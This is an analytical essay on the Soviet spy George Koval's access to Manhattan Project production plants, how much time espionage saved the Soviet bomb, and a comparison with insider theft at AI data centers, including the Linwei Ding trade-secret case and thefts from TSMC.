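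According to official figures from 1951, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project in one way or another. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union, so roughly half the workforce was looking for uranium or mining it. The weapons laboratory, the plutonium center and the enrichment plants had about 100,000 people between them.

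The shortage of uranium also held up the reactors. Zhang writes that for a long time it kept Soviet reactor theory, design and construction from developing independently. American reactor data helped because the scientists could work from a proven design while they waited for uranium. But the GRU had delivered the most detailed reactor papers in June 1944, before Koval reached Oak Ridge.

One well-documented saving of time passes all four parts of the test. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt, and Khariton had it shipped home. He later recalled that, according to Kurchatov, this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Moscow did not have this material, it reached the people who needed it, they put it into the reactor, and uranium was what the reactor lacked. The uranium oxide came from a search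 of occupied Germany, not from spying on the Americans. Nobody has shown that any of Koval's reports saved time in this way.

The experimental reactor started in December 1946. The first industrial reactor started on June 19, 1948, but then broke down. Holloway says the problems closed the first reactor for a year. If he means the industrial one, the closure was probably shorter. The bomb test came only fourteen months after that reactor started, so a full year's closure would have left about two months to produce the plutonium. The interruption was still serious, because there was no other source of plutonium on that scale.

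Monsanto's experience gives a rough idea of whether polonium could have caused a delay of its own if Koval had sent nothing. Monsanto's chemists moved into the old seminary in October 1943 and had a settled production procedure by September 1945, about 23 months later. The table applies the same period to Soviet chemists, as if they had started from nothing when the GRU received Koval's description.

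| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The GRU receives Koval's description of polonium production | February 1946 |
| The Soviet experimental reactor starts | December 1946 |
| Soviet chemists settle on a polonium procedure, at Monsanto's pace | January 1948 |
| The first industrial reactor starts | June 1948 |
| The first Soviet bomb test | August 1949 |

By this estimate, they would have finished five months before the industrial reactor started and nineteen months before the test. They could have taken almost twice as long as Monsanto and still been ready. Saving several months on the chemistry would have meant a longer wait for the plutonium, not an earlier test.

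The comparison is crude. Monsanto worked in a rich country that the war had not damaged, and it could irradiate its bismuth in the X-10 reactor from early on. Soviet chemists had to wait for a reactor, so part of their work could not begin in 1946, although they might have started with residues from a radium refinery, as Monsanto had. Because polonium decays so quickly, they also needed a working process and a fresh supply shortly before the test. If they ran into serious trouble in early 1949, a good description of Dayton's method could have become valuable then. Holloway's account of the delays covers plutonium and enriched uranium but not polonium.

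Koval's information could still have saved effort. A few good chemists not needed for polonium work could have worked on separating plutonium, which did affect when the bomb was ready. Estimating any time saved in months would require knowing who those chemists were and what they did instead.

### How much time did all the spying save?

Estimates of the total time saved by espionage start with how long the Soviet Union would have taken without it. Holloway believes it had the physicists to build a bomb without espionage, "though I think more slowly". Zhang agrees that it could have completed all the research independently, but with considerably more time and resources. Neither account gives a figure for the difference. The question is sensitive in Russia, where Holloway found a bitter dispute in the 1990s between defenders of the scientists and defenders of the intelligence services. He thought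 the dispute reflected a fear that Russia was condemned to keep borrowing or stealing from the West.

American surprise in 1949 is a poor measure of how much time spies saved the Soviet program. In October 1946 the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and American analysts later leaned toward 1953. Some of the four-year gap between 1949 and 1953 must come from mistakes in the forecast, since American intelligence knew very little about the Soviet program. The bomb was also late by the Soviets' own schedule. Kurchatov had originally promised it for 1947, and Beria had to explain to Stalin that the project could not meet its dates.

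The delay in enrichment suggests a better rough estimate of the time saved. Zhang says that Soviet scientists had been studying the gun method before they learned of implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb. Without information on the American plutonium design, they might have built a uranium bomb once they had enough enriched uranium, around 1951, about two years after the actual test. The true figure could be smaller, because Soviet physicists might have designed their own plutonium bomb before then. It could also be larger, because spies had helped with enrichment too, and without them the uranium might have come later.

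However much time espionage saved the Soviet program, historians can't divide it among the spies. Suppose Fuchs and Koval both reported a fact that saved the program six months. Losing either man's report would have made no difference, because the other's would have been enough. Losing both would have delayed the program six months. An equal split would credit each man with three months, but no combination of missing reports would have caused a three-month delay.

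Confirmation can save time by persuading hesitant leaders to act. Beria distrusted the British report in 1941, for example, and a timely second source might have persuaded him sooner. But Koval's reports from Dayton came too late for this. The Americans had shown on August 6, 1945 that an atomic bomb worked, and two weeks later Stalin made the Soviet bomb a crash program. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. When the description of Dayton's method arrived a month later, Soviet leaders were already convinced that the project was worthwhile.

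### The documents that would settle it

Historians would start with the GRU's file on Koval, but it would help only if it contained his reports and the dates the GRU received them. They could then compare each report with earlier intelligence. They would also need the complete Soviet copies of what Fuchs and the other Los Alamos spies sent about the initiator, to see whether Koval could have added anything.

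The GRU's letters forwarding material to Kurchatov or the officials above him could show whether Koval's reports reached the bomb program. These letters might survive in the recipients' files even if the GRU never opens its own. The Presidential Archive in Moscow holds the papers of the top policy-making bodies, but Holloway described it in 1996 as closed to foreign scholars.

Technical reports from the Soviet laboratories that worked on polonium between 1946 and 1949 would show what the chemists tried and when they settled on a method. The project's schedules and progress reports from 1948 and 1949 would show whether anyone ever had to wait for polonium. If the plutonium was ready last, Koval's description could not have brought the test forward, even if the chemists followed it closely.

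Kurchatov regularly wrote evaluations of the intelligence he received, saying what was new, what agreed with Soviet results and what he still needed. If he read Koval's description of polonium production in 1946, he may well have written a page about it. That page might be the most revealing document on whether Koval's reports shortened the Soviet program.

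## Whether Soviet intelligence set out to reach the plants

Writers sometimes describe George Koval's career as a planned infiltration of the plants that made the bomb's materials. The Federalist, for example, calls him a spy "carefully embedded into the Manhattan Project". If the GRU planned it, the case shows a spy service choosing production sites and getting a man into two of them. But the US Army may have sent him there by chance, which would show that a service can gather intelligence from sites it never targeted.

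There is good evidence that the GRU trained Koval before posting him to America, and some evidence that it told him what to collect once he was inside Oak Ridge. There is very little evidence that it chose Oak Ridge as a target and looked for a way in, so it could have posted him without knowing what he would find.

### The target he was given

The GRU chose American military research on chemical and biological weapons as Koval's target. The assignment suited a chemist who could pass as an ordinary American. Accounts of his career give little detail about what, if anything, he learned.

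The mission also explains why Koval's handlers, by Vladimir Lota's account, tried to keep him out of the Army. They would hardly have done so if they had hoped to use the Army to get him into the bomb project.

Lota's version is more believable because it doesn't flatter the GRU. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) identifies Lota as the pen name of Vladimir Boiko, a retired GRU colonel. He would presumably have been glad to report that his old service had planned Koval's posting from the start.

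### The case that the GRU steered him

According to the CIA review of her biography of Koval, Ann Hagedorn notes that some people, unnamed in the review, see his posting to Oak Ridge as a clever GRU maneuver. There is some evidence for this view, since nobody has explained exactly how the Army picked him, and he had shown an interest in atomic science, or at least in atomic scientists, three years earlier.

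That interest goes back to Koval's chemistry classes at Columbia University in the fall of 1941. Hagedorn thinks he hoped to befriend the head of the chemistry department, who was a close colleague of the head of physics, and hear about the latest research through him. J. E. Leonardson, the CIA reviewer, adds that Moscow already knew of the American atomic program by then. So the GRU may have wanted Koval to gather intelligence on atomic research as well as chemical weapons.

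But an interest in Columbia's physicists is very different from a plan to reach Oak Ridge, which the Army had not begun to build in 1941. The Army created the SED, the unit that took Koval there, three months after it inducted him, so the GRU could not have been aiming for that unit when he entered the Army.

The GRU's information also makes it unlikely that it steered Koval to Oak Ridge. In June 1944 Moscow received a letter from Arthur Adams, a GRU officer in New York with a source inside the bomb project. Klehr and Haynes report that the letter located the plants in New Mexico and Mississippi, but Oak Ridge is in Tennessee. Another GRU report mentioned the Oak Ridge reactor in July, and Koval arrived there in August. Unless the GRU had better information from someone else, it would have had only a few weeks to identify the site and arrange a soldier's transfer there.

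A Soviet plan to place Koval at the plants would also have needed help from someone who controlled Army assignments, and no published account names such a person. About a dozen of Koval's classmates at City College went into the SED with him, so the Army was evidently selecting technically trained men in batches. That is enough to explain why he was one of them.

John Earl Haynes calls Koval's posting "sheer luck" in his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and Hagedorn thinks it was probably an ordinary Army decision. Robert Norris also calls it lucky, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying that such things "could not have been planned by the Soviets or anyone". That goes a little too far, since a well-placed accomplice could have arranged a transfer, but there is no sign of such an accomplice.

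Koval may have influenced his Army assignment himself. Leonardson writes that he stayed at Columbia only long enough to make contacts and improve his résumé, and The Times of Israel reports that the Army valued his chemistry course there. Listing the course on his Army papers made a technical assignment more likely, but such an assignment could have taken him to many places besides Oak Ridge.

David Greenglass, a communist and a machinist, was posted to Los Alamos without any Soviet officer arranging it. The Army drafted him and assigned him to an engineering detachment that it happened to send there. Haynes says the KGB recruited him only after his wife had told the Rosenbergs about his secret project in New Mexico. His case is a counterexample to the remark that opens The Federalist's review of Hagedorn's book, in which Malcolm Nance, a former National Security Agency cryptographer, says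 that for an old spy nothing happens by coincidence.

### Preparation and instructions

The GRU deserves more credit for its preparation. It had recruited an American-born chemist, sent him back to the United States under his own name, and given him a handler and a working network in New York. Leonardson thinks the network shows how well the Soviets prepared for opportunities "that might come years in the future".

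Through the network, Koval could report as soon as he had information to pass on. Hagedorn writes that Koval used his leave from Oak Ridge to meet his handlers in New York. Other spies had much more trouble making contact. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, decided in 1944 to help the Soviet Union and then struggled to find an intelligence officer who would listen. The KGB lost touch with Klaus Fuchs for months after the project moved him to Los Alamos, because he didn't know whom to contact there and the KGB didn't know where he was.

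None of this preparation was specific to atomic plants. A trained chemist with a handler would have been just as useful at a poison gas laboratory, the kind of place the GRU had in mind.

The evidence that the GRU gave Koval instructions at Oak Ridge is a statement by Lota, which Smithsonian Magazine summarizes as Koval being "charged with keeping track" of the polonium there. The summary doesn't specify who gave him this task. It may have been the GRU, as most readers would assume, but keeping track of a dangerous radioactive material could equally have been part of his Army job as a health physicist. If the Army gave him the task, the statement shows only that he had access to the polonium.

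Lota is also an unreliable source on such details. In the same book, he says an American scientist named Martin Kemp, who supposedly fell gravely ill in September 1944, supplied thousands of pages of atomic documents. Klehr and Haynes found that "Kemp" was almost certainly the GRU's code name for Clarence Hiskey, its source on gaseous diffusion. A 1948 Soviet message, made public in 2009, said that Kemp's identity had been completely revealed, and Hiskey was the only source who fit that description. Klehr and Haynes conclude that some of Lota's claims were disinformation.

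The GRU probably still gave Koval instructions of some kind. He met his handlers regularly, and an officer who learned that his agent worked near an unfamiliar material would naturally ask for more information about it. On this reading, the GRU became interested in polonium because Koval was already working near it. Only a dated message from Moscow could show whether the GRU's interest came before his access.

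### Other sources on the production side

Both Soviet services made the American bomb a priority, but at first they focused more on finding people than on finding sites. Haynes says that in early 1942 Moscow sent the KGB's New York station the names of leading American scientists to approach. The station never successfully contacted any of them.

The KGB did want practical knowledge. In 1943 Boris Podolsky, a theoretical physicist at the University of Cincinnati, gave the Soviet embassy a memorandum on gaseous diffusion. He hoped for a senior scientific post in the Soviet Union. The KGB met him several times and lost interest, because it had plenty of theorists and wanted people working on the bomb.

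Russell McNutt is the clearest case of Soviet intelligence targeting a production plant. He was a civil engineer and a communist who knew Julius Rosenberg from their student days. The KGB had briefed Rosenberg on the bomb project and asked him to find sources, and he urged McNutt to apply to Kellex, the firm designing the K-25 diffusion plant. Kellex hired him. Both Kellex and the KGB then wanted McNutt to move to Oak Ridge, but he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York and didn't want to raise his children somewhere so bleak. Haynes says the KGB was displeased but could do nothing.

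Clarence Hiskey gave the GRU information about production from inside the project's laboratories. The KGB spent a long time trying to recruit him, without knowing that the GRU already had. How much he handed over is uncertain. Adams sent Moscow about 1,000 pages on film with samples of uranium and beryllium in mid-1944, and the GRU passed on another 3,869 pages that August. Klehr and Haynes think some of this material may have come from someone else.

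Adams, Hiskey's contact, was an illegal, an intelligence officer working abroad without official cover. He had entered from Canada in 1938 with false papers and the backing of a company that apparently never did any business. When the Army was about to remove Hiskey from the project, he tried to arrange a replacement. He flew to Cleveland, on a reservation Adams had made, and set up a future meeting between Adams and John Chapin, another chemist on the project. Adams too was deliberately targeting the project, but he was trying to recruit men who already had access rather than place his own man in a plant.

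In October 1944 FBI agents secretly searched Adams's hotel room and found notes that mentioned K-25. Koval had been at Oak Ridge for about two months, so he could have been the source. Hiskey seems at least as likely, since he had worked on the process that K-25 used, and Koval is said to have avoided every Soviet spy except his handler.

A Soviet source could apparently end up at an atomic plant and be of no use there. Alfred Slack, an American chemist, gave the KGB courier Harry Gold information about the military explosive RDX while working at a plant in Kingsport, Tennessee, and later worked at Oak Ridge. In 1950 he pleaded guilty to espionage for passing the RDX information, but there is no good public evidence that he reported anything from Oak Ridge.

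Oscar Seborer, another SED soldier, is the closest parallel to Koval. The Army sent him to Oak Ridge in 1943, according to *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes 2019), or in 1944, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He then worked at Los Alamos on the bomb's electrical firing circuits. A 1947 KGB message says that the spy group he apparently belonged to dated from 1945 and had hardly been used. Klehr and Haynes suspect that the group had earlier worked for the GRU, because its organizer knew Adams, but they call the evidence circumstantial. So it is unclear whether Seborer was already a spy when the Army sent him to Oak Ridge.

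In the same 1947 message, Moscow asked its officers to find out whether Seborer could return to Los Alamos. He applied for a civilian job there in May and withdrew the application a month later, for unknown reasons. Koval's handler had probably also been disappointed in 1946, when Koval turned down a civilian job at Dayton. Hagedorn thinks the handler wanted him to take it.

Soviet officers apparently tried four times to get a source into a particular workplace. They succeeded only with McNutt's job at Kellex. The other three plans failed because McNutt, Koval and Seborer declined or backed out. The Army, looking for soldiers with technical skills, sent Koval and Seborer to Oak Ridge and Greenglass to Los Alamos. Historians have found no sign that the Soviets helped arrange those assignments.

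### How unusual Koval was

*The Soviet intelligence illegals program in the face of counterintelligence pressure* (Riehle, 2026) examines sixty-two illegals whom the Soviet services sent, or meant to send, to the United States and Canada between the Second World War and the end of the Soviet Union. Riehle, a former US counterintelligence analyst, names Koval as one of three GRU illegals who operated during the war and whom the FBI learned of only after they had left. One of the others, a woman code-named "Jane" or "Frances", stayed for about eighteen years, and almost nothing is known about what she did.

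Escaping detection was therefore unusual, but Koval's job was even rarer. Most of the illegals in the study handled other spies, ran communications or spent years establishing their cover. The most famous of them, William Fisher, better known as Rudolf Abel, lived in the United States for nine years. Fisher accomplished little, according to Vasiliy Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who copied many of the agency's files. Albert Dittrich, who arrived in 1978, spent ten years trying to get an American passport.

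In Riehle's study, the closest parallel to Koval's access is the case of Shota Tkeshelashvili and Izabella Stepanyan, a married couple whom the KGB's predecessor sent into Iran in 1952 disguised as refugees. Their mission was to emigrate to the United States, and they did. The CIA then hired them both. In Greece, he worked for a CIA-sponsored radio station and she translated intelligence material. Here too, an American employer seems to have given Soviet agents better access than their own service had planned.

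The study probably undercounts GRU successes. Mitrokhin had no access to information on the GRU's illegals, so Riehle's information on them comes mostly from American and Canadian counterintelligence files. An illegal who worked at a secret plant and never came under suspicion would be missing from those files. Even so, Riehle names at least five GRU illegals in the United States during the war. With that many in the country, it is less surprising that the Army happened to draft one, Koval, who had the skills the bomb project needed.

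It later became much harder for Soviet intelligence to send someone like Koval. He and Francia Mitynin, the third of the undetected GRU illegals, were among the thousands of foreigners who had moved to the Soviet Union in the 1920s and 1930s. These immigrants spoke their native languages perfectly and knew how to behave in their old countries. Soviet services also gave other agents the immigrants' identities. By 1960 few usable identities were left, and the KGB had to rely more on East Germans and Czechoslovaks.

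Travel documents also became an obstacle. Koval said he walked past border control in San Francisco in 1940. In 1955 a KGB illegal in Brazil, posing as an American by birth, applied for a US passport. The State Department offered one to him but not to his wife, and only for travel to the United States, so he turned it down. The KGB dropped plans to move another couple from Argentina after learning that the FBI had the husband's fingerprints from his visits to American ports.

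Defectors and double agents did more damage, because each one could expose others. Kaarlo Tuomi had a background much like Koval's. He was born in the United States, moved to the Soviet Union in 1933 and returned as a GRU illegal in 1959. The FBI arrested him almost immediately and ran him as a double agent for three years. His information helped the FBI find another GRU illegal, Leonard Lebedinskiy, who identified a third, Maria Dobrova. By then the FBI knew how the GRU trained and communicated with its illegals, which it had not known in Koval's day.

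These obstacles affected people arriving from abroad. They would not have hindered McNutt, Hiskey or Seborer, who were Americans with real histories and did not need false passports. The GRU became far more cautious about illegals after 1962, when the Soviet authorities arrested Oleg Penkovskiy, a GRU officer who had been spying for the West. It canceled a long-term assignment in Canada for which it had recruited Vitaliy Shlykov, who later said that it stopped sending its officers on such missions.

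## What a spy could take from an AI data center

George Koval's value as a spy depended on what the plants at Oak Ridge and Dayton held and how much of it his job let him see. The same is true of a spy at an AI data center, where a company trains and runs its models. This comparison is an inference from recent court cases and from historians' and reviewers' accounts of Koval, which don't make it themselves.

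### What the building contains

A company trains a large AI model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, images and other data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Google's AI data centers are a good example because American prosecutors had to explain them to a court in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer.

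The calculations run on specialized chips. Google buys graphics processing units (GPUs) from another company and designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs). Its engineers put several chips in a custom-built machine, stack the machines in racks, and connect the racks until thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The site has to supply them with power and cooling. Special network cards move data quickly between machines so that the servers' main processors don't have to.

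Several layers of software run the hardware. The most important is probably the cluster management system, which prosecutors called the "brain" of the data center. It prioritizes tasks and assigns them to the chips.

A finished data center needs few people for its size. Electricians and cooling technicians keep the building running, hardware technicians replace failed machines, network engineers maintain the connections, and guards control the doors. The people who ran the process at Oak Ridge had to be in the plant, but the researchers who design a model rarely need to be in the data center, because they send their work to the chips over a network.

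The data center job closest to Koval's as a roving health physicist is probably diagnosing faults. A computation that uses thousands of chips can stall because of a bad chip, a loose cable, a cooling pump or a software error, so the people who find the cause need to see much of the system. Ding's job was about as broad, although he wrote software instead of repairing machines. He was allowed to read confidential information about Google's hardware, its cluster software and the AI models that ran on them.

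The most valuable thing in an AI data center may belong to a tenant. Google leases part of its AI data centers to other companies, which train their own models there. A technician who works for the data center's owner could therefore repair machines that hold another company's weights, even though that company never hired or vetted him.

### Weights, methods and scale

A spy could take three kinds of information from such a place, and each has a rough counterpart in Koval's case.

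| What a spy could take | Counterpart in Koval's case | What the recipient could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The enriched uranium and polonium themselves | Run the model, given enough chips |
| Methods of building and running large clusters | The description of how Dayton made polonium | Build its own cluster with fewer mistakes |
| Facts about scale and schedule | The rise in polonium output from 300 to 500 curies a month | Estimate how large a model a rival is training, and when it will be ready |

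The weights are wherever the company trains or runs the model. A popular model therefore has copies in several data centers, including some that weren't used to train it.

Methods include how to connect the chips, how to divide a job among them, and how to keep the job running when some chips fail. Engineers write most of this down in documents and code, which they can usually read from an office far from the machines. A technician in the building would learn only part of it, as Koval would have at the K-25 plant.

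Scale is the easiest of the three to observe from inside. Anyone who installs racks knows roughly how many there are, and a sudden rise in cooling demand may show that a large job has started.

### Reporting on uranium and copying weights

Koval could tell Moscow that Oak Ridge was enriching uranium, but the Soviet Union still had to find ore and build its own plants to get any. If he had stolen some of the metal, he could have taken only what he could carry, and the plant could have noticed the loss by weighing what was left.

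A model's weights are information, so a copy is as good as the original. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. After a theft, the owner still has the original, so nothing is missing, and the recipient avoids the whole expense of training the model. A spy at a data center could in principle deliver its finished product, which Koval could not do at Oak Ridge.

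A stolen model is still worth less than the ability to make one. The recipient needs chips to run it, and a great many to serve a large number of users. The recipient also gets only one model, which newer ones will overtake. Polonium decays quickly, so the method for making it was likewise worth more than any single batch. Weights don't decay, but a country that could only copy them would have to steal again for every new model.

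Copying also makes methods easier to steal. Koval could report only what he understood of the things he saw, heard or read. An engineer who copies a design document gets all of it, including the parts he doesn't understand, which the people who receive it can work out later.

### What the size of a cluster reveals

Suppose a spy learns that a company is training one model on 200,000 chips, that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the job will take 90 days. An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so they achieve only a fraction of their top speed, which engineers call utilization. The example assumes 40 percent. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

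200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations.

This job would take about sixty times the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A rival could compare the total with its own training jobs to get a rough idea of how big an advance to expect. If it also knew the starting date, it could estimate when the model would be finished.

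Much of this no longer requires a spy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, publishes estimates of the size of large AI data centers based on satellite images and permits. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment visible from above gives a good idea of how much power a site can use. If each chip, with its share of the networking and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts, then a 280-megawatt site can power about 200,000 chips. The estimate would be off if the owner installed a different type of chip or left some halls empty, but it would probably be the right order of magnitude.

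Outsiders know much less about how the owner uses the chips. A photograph doesn't show whether all the chips are training one model or some are serving customers, or when a job began. The ranges in this table are only illustrative, but they show how much an insider could add.

| | Example | What an outsider might know | What an insider might know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on the job | 200,000 | 150,000 to 250,000 | 200,000 |
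| Operations a second, per chip | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Utilization | 40% | 30% to 50% | 30% to 50% |
| Length of the job | 90 days | 60 to 120 days | 90 days |
| Total operations | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ to 7.8 × 10²⁶ |

The outsider's highest estimate is more than five times their lowest, while the insider's highest is less than twice their lowest. An engineer who worked on the cluster software could probably look up the utilization too, which would remove most of the remaining uncertainty.

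In 1945 Moscow had no public estimates of Dayton's output, so Koval's production figures were hard to replace. A spy who reported only the size of a modern data center would mostly confirm public estimates. He would be more useful if he reported what the chips were doing and when they had started doing it.

### Three views of where the danger lies

If a spy can copy the finished product at the plant, the plant needs as much protection as the laboratory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for something close to this in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted data centers for the most advanced models, including those that only run the models, to have physical security comparable to that of the most secure military bases. The best argument for this view is that a spy can copy model weights at a data center. The Manhattan Project had some reason to worry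 more about Los Alamos than about its plants, because a spy could carry away a bomb design on paper but not a supply of uranium. That reason doesn't apply to weights. RAND's five security levels are also a scale for protecting weights, which are stored in the data center.

Others would put research staff and their code first, because a rival can get much of the rest legally. It can buy GPUs, rent a data center, and estimate a competitor's scale from satellite images. The only way to buy a researcher's knowledge of which training methods work and which failed is to hire the researcher. This knowledge also stays useful for the next model, and a researcher can pass it on in conversation without copying a file. Aschenbrenner partly shares this view. In the same essays, he treated the leak of research secrets as the more urgent problem at the time, but thought the theft of weights would become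 more important as models improved.

A third view is that placed agents are now secondary, because an intelligence service can steal files remotely, faster and for less money. Koval had worked for the GRU for about five years before he reached Oak Ridge, and he apparently got there by luck. Someone who breaks into a company's network from abroad needs no false biography, runs little risk of arrest and can try many companies at once. A data center that serves customers also has to be connected to the outside world, which a uranium plant did not.

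None of the lawyers and officials in the recent prosecutions argued for the third view, which isn't surprising, because prosecutors need a defendant they can arrest. A foreign officer who breaks into a network from his own country will almost never stand trial. Court cases may therefore make insiders look more important than they are, relative to remote intruders. The cases are much better evidence of what insiders take and how they get it.

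### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Ding moved to the United States in 2010 to study for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. According to the indictment, he copied confidential files to a personal account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023.

Published figures for how much he took vary because they measure different things. The indictment cites more than 1,000 files of confidential information. At the trial, prosecutors described more than 500, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The government counted only 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the stolen material at more than two thousand pages.

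The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Three cover Google's own TPU chips, the machines and systems built around them, and the software that manages them. Two cover its GPU machines and their software, and two cover its network card. The list is close to an inventory of the data center, from single chips to the software that turns thousands of them into a supercomputer, but it doesn't include any model's weights. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

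Ding was preparing a career in China at the same time. Less than a month after his first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, began sending him emails indicating that Rongshu had offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to develop a cluster management system. He circulated a document there that mentioned experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He didn't tell Google about either company.

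Google discovered the theft late and partly by luck. In early December 2023 it noticed further uploads that Ding had made while he was in China. He told an investigator that he had made them to keep a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on December 26. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was more than nineteen months old. It also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office, at his request, while he was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

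The trial in San Francisco lasted eleven days. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, because Google had not taken reasonable care of them. They said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. According to the indictment, however, Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work concerned them. Both accounts could be partly true, because the "many" documents may not have included the 105 that mattered most. On January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

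An FBI official called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but it stood for less than seven months. Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In June Judge Vince Chhabria refused to order a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company. On August 20 he acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand.

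Timing seems to have weakened the prosecution's case. The thefts in the indictment ended in April 2023, but most of the evidence about the Chinese state, such as Ding's application to a government talent program in Shanghai, came from the last months of that year. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Judge Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the Chinese government or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. The judge thought that by late 2023 Ding only hoped to make money from it.

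On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months in prison less one day and two years of supervised release. He also fined him $25,000 and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought that too lenient. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. At the hearing Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", which fits poorly with the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" that Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes from his August ruling.

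The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the startup program MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Ding's lawyers had already described Zhisuan as defunct. MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The indictment describes a signed agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of the company in return for capital,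 but perhaps the capital was never paid.

### What Ding's case suggests about the three views

Ding's case shows what someone with a technical job and broad access could take. He was not a penetration agent like Koval. No foreign service is known to have trained or sent him, and the judge found insufficient evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government when he copied the files.

Ding's case supports the view that a data center's secrets need strong protection, but gives little support to guarding the building. Ding worked in an ordinary Google office, and the published accounts don't describe him entering a data center. He had no need to, because the documents were on the company's network, so stronger fences around Google's data centers would not have stopped him. Koval, by contrast, had to be at Oak Ridge and Dayton to learn how those sites worked.

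The case also suggests that a rival can't simply buy an equivalent facility. Ding told investors that his company could replicate Google's AI supercomputer and that he was one of ten people in the world who could do it. That pitch would have been weak if anyone could buy such a system. A buyer could get the GPUs, but not Google's methods for making thousands of them work together. Investors do fall for exaggerated claims, though, so the pitch is only modest evidence of the methods' value.

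Prosecutors said the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" and undercut a decade of Google's work. His lawyer replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. As with Koval, the evidence of what Ding could take is much better than the evidence of what anyone did with it. The documents about TPUs would have been hard to use without a factory able to make such chips. The cluster software looks more useful, because a company could apply its methods to chips it had bought, and Zhisuan planned to develop software of this kind.

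Ding's methods also blur the distinction between a placed agent and a remote intruder. He was an insider, but he moved the files over a network, and he made the December 2023 uploads from China. An employee with a valid account can do much from abroad that an intruder could do only after breaking in. So even if remote theft is the main danger, employees can be part of it, since a foreign service might find it easier to recruit or impersonate one than to defeat the company's defenses.

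We can't learn much about research staff from any of this. Ding worked on infrastructure, and a researcher who described a training method to a friend at another company would probably have left no file transfers for Google to find. Researchers could be the main target even if there are few prosecutions.

### Thefts from chip makers

The factories that make a data center's chips also have secrets. Two recent Taiwanese cases concern trade secrets of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corp. (TSMC), which makes advanced chips for Nvidia, Apple and others.

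In the first case, the information went to one of TSMC's suppliers. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chipmaking equipment company. According to the Associated Press's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026), the court found that he used his friendships with former colleagues to obtain confidential material, which he photographed and copied to help his new employer win more business from TSMC. The judge thought he mainly wanted to do better at his job.

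Prosecutors charged him in August 2025, and the court sentenced him to ten years in prison on April 27, 2026. It sentenced three TSMC employees to between two and six years and gave an employee of Tokyo Electron's subsidiary a suspended ten-month sentence (Taipei Times, 2026). It also fined Tokyo Electron about $4.8 million, in the first case against a company under Taiwan's National Security Act. Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found that the company organized the theft. In July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of two former TSMC employees in a trade-secret case, presumably this one, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026).

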